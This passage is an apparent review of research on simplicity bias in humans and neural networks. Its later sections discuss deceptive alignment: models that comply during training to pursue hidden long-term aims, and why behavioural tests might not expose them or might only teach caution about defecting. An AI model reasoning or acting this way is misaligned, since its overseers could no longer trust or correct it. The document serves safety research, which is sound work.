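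- **Volume** is the number of distinguishable sources a shape contains, which for these lines depends on length. One line was three times as long as the other.
- **Robustness** depends on how a shape curves near the best fit. One curve bent around the area where the dots were ambiguous, and the other bent away from it.

Four groups totaling 202 people each saw one pair of shapes in 500 trials. The researchers estimated a weight for each component, which measures how strongly it affected people's choices relative to distance. A weight of 1 matches an ideal Bayesian, and a weight of 0 means the person picks the nearest shape.

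| Component | Weight when people judged the source | Weight when people judged the nearest shape |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Boundary | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Volume | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Robustness | 2.21 | 2.27 |

The first column of weights comes from the task described so far. People were sensitive to all four components, but only the weight for boundary was close to ideal.

The weights are multiples of penalties that differ in size, so the component with the highest weight isn't necessarily the one people most needed to take into account. For ten dots, the ideal dimensionality penalty favours the point by a factor of only about 1.26, but people exaggerated this penalty, and their weight of 4.66 raises the factor to about 3. The ideal volume penalty favours the shorter line by a factor of 3, but people nearly ignored it, and their weight of 0.23 reduces the factor to about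 1.3.

Participants probably did not learn these preferences during the experiment, because taking complexity into account improves accuracy by only about one percentage point, or five trials in 500, and they found out their score only after each block of 100 trials. People whose weights were further from 1 tended to be less accurate, especially for dimensionality and robustness, so a preference for simplicity helps in this task only if it is roughly the right strength.

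### When simplicity is the wrong guide

In a second experiment, Piasini and colleagues asked 201 new participants which shape was closest to the centre of the dots. Complexity is irrelevant to this question, so a preference for the simpler shape can only cause mistakes. People kept the preference anyway, as the last column of the table shows. Only the weight for dimensionality fell substantially, and it was still more than twice the ideal for the original task.

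The researchers also trained 50 neural networks on each version of the task. Each network received the coordinates of the dots and pictures of the two shapes. Networks trained to identify the source did better than people and had weights close to the ideal ones. Networks trained to identify the nearest shape had weights near zero for all four components.

The networks acquired a preference for simpler shapes only when the training answers rewarded it, while people showed the preference under both sets of instructions. But the two groups were prepared very differently. Each network trained on 250,000 trials of a single version of the task, with the correct answers provided. People had a short tutorial and brought a lifetime of habits. Giving people thousands of trials with immediate feedback would be a fairer test of whether they can drop the preference. A fairer test of the networks would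 train them on many other tasks first and then change only the instructions.

The experiment also concerns a different simplicity bias from the one in earlier sections. Here, the shapes are hypotheses that the network receives as input, and the experiment tests whether it favours the less flexible one. Simplicity bias in training is a preference among the functions that the network could compute. A network that ignores the complexity of the shapes may still be strongly biased towards simple functions, and "choose the nearest shape" may itself be a simple function. The close match with Bayes in the source task fits the earlier argument that Bayesian forecasts minimise log loss.

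Piasini and colleagues think people kept their preference because they were unsure which location on each shape was closest and averaged over the possibilities without meaning to. Poor eyesight alone wouldn't explain the choices, because in the researchers' simulations, noise in the perceived position of the dots pushed choices towards the line rather than the point. But people might have other visual habits, such as misjudging distances to certain shapes, that would produce similar choices without averaging.

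### The reviewers' objections

One of the three reviewers of *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* at the journal eLife questioned whether sensitivity to the four components amounts to a preference for simpler shapes. The researchers replied that "preference" should mean choosing the simpler shape when both fit equally well. This preference is visible in the raw choices, without any fitted model, because people often chose the point even when the dots were slightly closer to the line.

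The same reviewer objected that four pairs of shapes might be too few to support general conclusions. The researchers replied that the boundary and robustness penalties varied from trial to trial with the position of the dots, so the experiment covered many values of each. They agreed that a wider range of shapes would be worth testing. The objection still applies to dimensionality and volume, which had only two values each. The weight of 4.66 is based on one comparison between a point and a line, and people may favour points for reasons unrelated to the number of parameters.

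Another reviewer doubted that people could calculate such penalties on the fly and asked whether they use simple shortcuts instead. The researchers had suggested that people give less weight to components that are harder to compute, and that volume is the hardest. They replied that this would be a good subject for a separate study, but that volume may not be hard to compute in this task because it depends only on the length of the line. If so, difficulty doesn't explain why people gave volume so little weight.

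One reviewer found the paper very hard to understand and was unsure how boundary and robustness relate to parsimony, although another called it well written. The researchers promised clearer explanations and agreed to state that by "decision-making" they meant something close to a perceptual judgment.

### Ranking curves

People also seem to favour simplicity when they judge curves. In one experiment in *The Human Kernel* (Wilson, Dann and colleagues, 2015), participants saw five data points and seven curves that might explain them, and ranked the curves from best to worst. The experiment collected 50 rankings for each of four data sets. The data came from a Gaussian process, here a probability distribution over smooth curves. Its *length-scale* sets how quickly a curve can bend, and a longer one gives a smoother, simpler curve.

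Of the seven curves, the one whose length-scale had the highest Bayesian evidence received the most first-place votes, at 37%. The curve that had generated the data and two simpler ones received 15% to 18% each, while the three more complex curves received few. When people departed from the Bayesian choice, they more often chose a curve that was too simple than one that was too complex. They also ranked one of the simple curves well above last place, although it had the lowest evidence.

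The Bayesian choice here is only the length-scale best supported by the five points, not the correct answer. Wilson and colleagues found that choosing the length-scale this way tends to produce curves that are too smooth. People who chose even simpler curves were therefore leaning further in the direction the method already errs.

Shah and colleagues' networks also kept relying on a simple feature when a complex one fitted better, but the two results are only loosely comparable. People ranked curves that someone else had drawn, while the networks had to find a rule by gradient descent, so the curve experiment doesn't test whether people find complex curves hard to discover.

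### Starting with the best constant answer

*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) more closely compares how people and networks learn, looking at the very start of training. It studies the best answer a learner can give while ignoring the input, which under a squared-error loss is the average of all the correct answers. If a label applies to half of the examples, the best constant answer gives it a value of 0.5. A constant is simpler than any linear classifier, so learning it would be an even earlier stage than the one Nakkiran and colleagues described.

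Rubruck and colleagues proved that, under certain symmetry conditions, networks that only multiply matrices and add *bias terms* first learn to give the same answer to every input. A bias term is an adjustable number that the network adds whatever the input is. Every example pushes the bias terms towards the average answer, but fewer examples support each feature that distinguishes inputs, so the network learns those features more slowly. Image classifiers showed the same early stage, even without bias terms, when the images had a lot in common. The stage disappeared when the experimenters removed the overlap between classes.

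Ten participants learned over three days which three plants belonged to each of eight planets. Some plants belonged to several planets and others to only one. A learner who ignores the planet and goes by overall frequency will choose the common plants even for planets where they don't belong. Both the participants and the networks made this mistake early on and then corrected it. A second group of 46 people learned more slowly but showed the same pattern. Linear networks without bias terms learned the task without making this mistake, so the mistake isn't a necessary stage in learning the task.

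The participants relied heavily on how common each plant was, but this need not conflict with base-rate neglect. The bead experiment measured how people combine an earlier belief with evidence they already understand. In the planet task, participants didn't yet know what the planets indicated, so the plants' frequencies were the most useful thing they had learned.

A Bayesian who didn't yet know which plants went with which planet would also rely on frequency. A sensible learner with little information might therefore make the same early mistake, and people and networks could make it for different reasons. Rubruck and colleagues compared the shapes of the learning curves, not their exact values, because people and networks learn on different timescales. They say their experiment can't show whether the human pattern comes from something like a bias term or from similarities among the planets,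 and they propose changing those similarities to find out.

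## Arguments about what simplicity bias and order effects imply

Some researchers argue that neural networks succeed because their simplicity bias acts as an Occam's razor, which helps them generalize. Others fear that the same bias, or the order in which a model acquires its abilities, could produce AI systems that behave well in training only because doing so serves other aims. Both arguments depend on assumptions that the experiments don't establish.

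### Simple classes and simple functions

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues assigned random labels to the images in a standard dataset, and ordinary large networks still learned the labels almost perfectly. The same networks predicted new images well when trained on correct labels, so a limit on what they can represent doesn't explain why they generalize. A popular explanation is that training tends to find simple functions among those that fit the data, and that simple functions tend to be right.

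In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object to the last step. Classical learning theory justifies a preference for simple *classes* of models. A class's *capacity* measures how flexibly its members can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is finite and there is enough data, every model in the class will probably have about the same error on new cases as on the training data.

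The guarantee comes from a small calculation. A rule that is wrong on at least 10% of cases has at most about a 1 in 38,000 chance of fitting 100 random examples perfectly. If a learner chooses among 1,000 rules fixed in advance, the chance that any bad rule fits all the examples is below 3%. With a million rules, the calculation gives no useful limit. The calculation uses only the number of rules, so each of the thousand could be enormously complicated. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) have one adjustable number but infinite capacity, because there are sets of points of every size for which some value of α produces any given labelling.

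The newer explanations appeal instead to a property of the individual function, such as smoothness or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects such a property to generalization as firmly as the classical theorems connect capacity to it. They argue that the newer explanations use the word "simplicity" where the earlier ones used a proof.

### A guarantee that depends on the code

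One reply is that individual functions do have a guarantee. Suppose someone fixes a code before seeing the data, in which each function has a description of K bits and no description is the beginning of another. With a probability of at least 95%, every function that fits m random examples perfectly then has an error rate of at most about

(0.69 K + 3) / m

A function that fits 10,000 examples and has a 500-bit description would be wrong on at most about 3.5% of new cases. For a 20,000-bit description, the formula gives an upper limit of more than 100%, which is no guarantee.

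Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss more refined bounds of this type, some of which give meaningful limits for real networks. They argue that such a bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the learning problem. The formula holds for any code, including one that gives short descriptions to functions that look very complicated.

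This answer is correct, but a similar point applies to the classical theory, as they acknowledge. A simple class ensures that training error is a good guide to error on new cases, but it doesn't ensure that the class contains a good model. Either way, someone has to choose a class or a code in advance, without knowing whether it will suit the problem. The remaining difference is that a function's description length depends on the language used, while a class's capacity doesn't depend on how its members are described.

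Kolmogorov complexity reduces this dependence without removing it. Translating between two general-purpose programming languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the function. But if the translator takes 1,000 bits, the choice of language could reverse the ranking of any two Boolean functions of seven inputs, since each can be described in 128 bits by listing its outputs. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the term "simplicity realism" for the view that simplicity is an objective property that the various measures track imperfectly, and declines to assume it. The measures that Valle Pérez and colleagues compared broadly agreed, which is some evidence for this view, though people chose all of them with similar ideas of simplicity in mind.

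### Why the bias might suit real data

A more modest explanation is that neural networks' simplicity bias suits the data people give them. When Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias, accuracy fell most on simple targets, as this explanation predicts.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several reasons why a simplicity bias might match the data. The world may be simple, but this is a strong metaphysical assumption. People may also collect and organize data in ways that make simple patterns easier to find. Or each kind of data may have its own structure. Robert Batterman and James Woodward, for example, attribute networks' success on photographs to particular statistical regularities, including correlations among many pixels. Damien Teney and colleagues argue that ReLU networks have a nearly ideal bias for classifying images but a poor one for tabular data.

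The third possibility is the easiest to test, because researchers can measure the structure of a data set and then change it. Accepting it also means giving up the most, because if the right bias differs between photographs and tables, networks succeed by having a bias that matches the particular kind of data, and Occam's razor no longer explains their success in general.

### Having a tendency and following a norm

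A network could usually learn simple functions without following parsimony as a norm, just as a ball rolls downhill without following a rule about slopes. To track the norm, it would need to prefer simplicity to the right degree and switch to a more complex rule when the evidence favours one. Shah and colleagues' networks kept using a simple feature when a more complex one fit better, while Marty and colleagues' networks switched at about the predicted amount of data.

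The preference for simple rules should also stay about the same when the data are rewritten in an equivalent form. Suppose the label is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. No linear classifier can compute this from the bits. Replacing each bit with whether the number of ones so far is odd preserves the information, and a very short program converts one string into the other, but the label is now the last entry. A learner that ranked rules by Kolmogorov complexity would rank this rule about the same in both versions, whereas gradient training learns the second far more easily.

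A learner that follows the norm should also recognise when simplicity is irrelevant. In the experiment with dots and shapes, networks did not prefer simpler shapes when the task was to find the nearest one, but each network had trained on only one version of the task. A harder test would train one network on many kinds of problem, where the simpler hypothesis is more likely to be true in only some of them, and then give it a new kind. If the network adjusted the strength of its preference for simpler hypotheses to fit the evidence, it would be doing what the norm requires, whatever its internal mechanism.

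### Deceptive alignment and path dependence

A model is *deceptively aligned* if it behaves as its developers want during training only because doing so serves some other aim, such as gaining influence later. During training, it may produce the same outputs as a model that shares the developers' aims, so the training data can't distinguish the two. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) concludes that the kind of model that results depends on the biases of the training process.

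The problem extends beyond deception. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from the principle that training selects motivations through the behaviour they produce, so several motivations can fit the same training behaviour equally well. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that AI models that behave very similarly in training can lead to radically different outcomes once people use them. It also concedes that the approach leaves out how an AI model's motivations might change when it reflects on them.

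In this debate, path dependence covers more than the effects of data order and initial weights. In 2022, Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger used the term for how strongly a model's behaviour depends on any detail of its training. They included differences between repeated runs, sensitivity to small changes in the training setup, and the survival of early internal structures. They grouped these properties because they expected them to be correlated, but said they had no proof.

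Carlsmith objects to grouping differences between training runs with lasting effects of the training path. Repeated runs might all end at the same model, even if only gradual construction would produce that model, and runs can differ without any lasting effect of the path. Hubinger cites repeated fine-tuning runs that generalize differently as evidence for high path dependence, and the agreement between SGD and the posterior as evidence for low path dependence. Carlsmith points out that the two findings are compatible, since independent samples from one posterior also differ.

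### Hubinger's two cases

Hubinger makes separate arguments for the cases of high and low path dependence, comparing three kinds of model that understand the developers' goal equally well. An *internally aligned* model has that goal as its own. A *corrigibly aligned* model aims to find out what the developers want and do it. A *deceptively aligned* model has an unrelated long-term aim and complies because doing so serves that aim.

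Under **high path dependence**, the outcome depends on which kind of model is easiest to reach through training. Early in training, a model picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal. In one experiment, an agent learned to go right instead of fetching a coin, because the coin had always been at the right-hand edge of the screen. More varied training can correct such a substitute, but with diminishing returns. Meanwhile, the model learns about the world, and eventually learns that it is in training. It then knows more about the developers' goal than its substitute captures, and any change that makes it use this knowledge improves its score.

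Perfecting the substitute aim takes many small corrections, and so does building an accurate pointer to what the developers want. Hubinger argues that extending the time span of the existing aim takes fewer changes. A model that aims to collect coins indefinitely, and understands training, has a reason to do whatever training rewards. Its score then doesn't depend on its long-term aim, so training does little to correct that aim.

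If path dependence is low, only the properties of the finished model matter. Hubinger describes that model as having knowledge of the world, a planning method and a goal. All three kinds of model need much the same knowledge and planning method, so they differ mainly in the complexity of their goals. An internally aligned model's goal has to specify everything the developers want, while a deceptive model can have the simplest long-term goal available. If those goals took 100 and 20 bits, a prior that halves with each extra bit would favour the deceptive model by a factor of about 10²⁴.

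A deceptive model also has to work out that it should comply, which makes it slower. Hubinger doubts that favoring fast computation would prevent deception. In a translation experiment he cites, the smallest networks that could just fit their training data generalized worst, so developers would have little reason to select for minimal computation. In 2022, he leaned slightly towards low path dependence and expected deception by default whether path dependence was high or low, though he conceded that real models would be messier.

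### Order as a protection against deception

Hubinger's reasoning also supports an argument against expecting deception. If a model has the right goal before it understands its own training, becoming deceptive would not improve its score. Language models may well develop in this order, because pretraining gives them concepts such as following instructions and acting ethically, and later training only has to connect their behaviour to those concepts. Even a flawed version of the goal need not lead to deception. A model that pursues a mistaken idea of what the developers want has no other goal to hide, and further training can correct the mistake.

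The argument also relies on gradient steps being local. Deception benefits a model only if it has a long-term aim and knows that it is in training. Either property alone gives it no reason to comply deceptively. An aim that extends only slightly further ahead gives no such reason either if training will continue beyond its horizon, and it may even lower the score by distracting the model from the current task. If neither property helps without the other, small steps may never produce both.

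Defenders of the original argument can answer that both properties could arise for reasons other than deception. Hubinger notes that a model acting in the world needs to know about its own situation, and Carlsmith expects developers to train models deliberately on long tasks. A model may also understand the developers' goal long before that goal controls its behaviour. Hubinger thought, however, that pretraining alone would probably not produce deception, because predicting text is a simple objective. The protective order is therefore most plausible for a model that gets its aims from a short stage of instruction training, and less plausible for one that spends much of its training pursuing distant goals.

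Existing experiments on order don't settle the matter. Early data can leave lasting effects on image classifiers, though a higher learning rate often removes them. The best time to introduce safety data depended on how the model generated its answers. None of these experiments tracked how a model's long-term aims develop.

### How much simpler a deceptive goal would be

Carlsmith accepts that a deceptive model could probably have a simpler goal, but expects the difference in simplicity to be tiny. Every capable model must represent concepts such as honesty and reward to understand the world, so a simpler goal reduces only the information needed to specify which concept the model's planning uses as a goal. Picking out one of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes about 50 bits. At one weight per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of the capacity of a model with a trillion weights.

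Whether 50 bits is small depends on how training rewards simplicity. The saving is negligible if simple goals help only by freeing weights for other uses, but it changes the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁵ if training samples from a prior that halves with each added bit. Hubinger says the size of the gap is unknown and that a gap of 10 bits would be far easier to overcome than one of 10,000. In the Boolean experiments, the prior over small functions was steep, but no one has measured the prior over a language model's goals.

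Carlsmith also finds one implication of the argument implausible. If training selected strongly for simple goals and the path didn't matter, a model should end up with the simplest possible long-term goal, even if that goal had no connection with its training. Carlsmith adds that the usual justification for Occam's razor doesn't carry over easily to goals. Simple beliefs may be more accurate because patterns in the world are simple, but there is no true goal for a model to discover. Gradient training could still favour simple goals without this justification, if it favours simple functions for mechanical reasons.

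In a related counting argument, deceptive models should be the more likely outcome because very many long-term goals would give a model a reason to comply in training, while few other goals would lead to equally good performance. By the same reasoning, networks would almost never generalize, since nearly all of the 2 × 10¹⁹ Boolean functions that fit 64 examples do badly on the other inputs. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* says that counting arguments in general are invalid without an account of the network's prior.

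Carlsmith largely agrees about the strict version. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ deceptive goals for every other suitable goal, 100 gradient steps that each halved the possibilities could cancel that advantage. But Carlsmith still gives weight to a looser version, in which deception should be taken seriously because many different goals could lead to it, until someone shows why training would avoid it. In 2023, Carlsmith estimated about a 25% chance of deception for a goal-directed model, somewhat more capable than people, trained by standard methods on varied long tasks.

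Simplicity bias could also cause misalignment without deception. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use singular learning theory to show that a Bayesian posterior can favour a simple, misaligned solution even when the intended behaviour fits the data best. Suppose a shortcut differs from the intended behaviour in one case in 100,000, which raises the average loss by 0.00005, and the shortcut's learning coefficient, a measure of its complexity, is lower by 100. The posterior would favour the shortcut until the dataset reached about 35 million examples.

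The calculation describes ideal Bayesian updating, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which SGD behaved similarly. Small transformers first approached a simpler solution, with a lower learning coefficient, and then moved to one with a higher coefficient. In this experiment, the simpler solution generalised and the later one memorised its training tasks, so a bias towards simplicity can work for or against the developers' intentions.

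### Premises that experiments could test

Several of the disagreements about deceptive alignment are empirical.

| Premise | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Early training has a lasting influence on a model's aims | Groups of runs with different early orders still act differently in new situations after the same long final stage | The groups become indistinguishable |
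| Models understand the intended goal before they form lasting aims | In saved intermediate versions, the concept of the goal guides behaviour before any other persistent aim does | Other aims come first and persist after the model understands the goal |
| Small steps can lead to deception | Slightly longer-term aims improve the training score at each stage | They lower the score until the aim is very long-term |
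| Training favours simple goals | Among goals that fit equally well, repeated runs favour those with shorter descriptions | Runs favour goals that were prominent in training, whatever their length |
| The advantage of a simpler goal outweighs the cost of extra reasoning | Deceptive solutions remain common when computation is scarce | They become rare |

Tests of simple goals would need a measure of simplicity fixed in advance, because otherwise researchers could label whichever goal the model learned as the simple one. They could run such tests on small models with planted goals, but the results might not carry over to models whose goals emerge on their own.

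Behaviour alone is also weak evidence about a capable model's aims, since a deceptive model would try to pass the tests. Hubinger suggests giving models what looks like a safe chance to defect, and expects this to expose some early deceptive models. But he warns that training a model not to defect in these situations might only make it more cautious about when it defects. Developers would then see the same improvement in behaviour whether or not the model's aims had changed.
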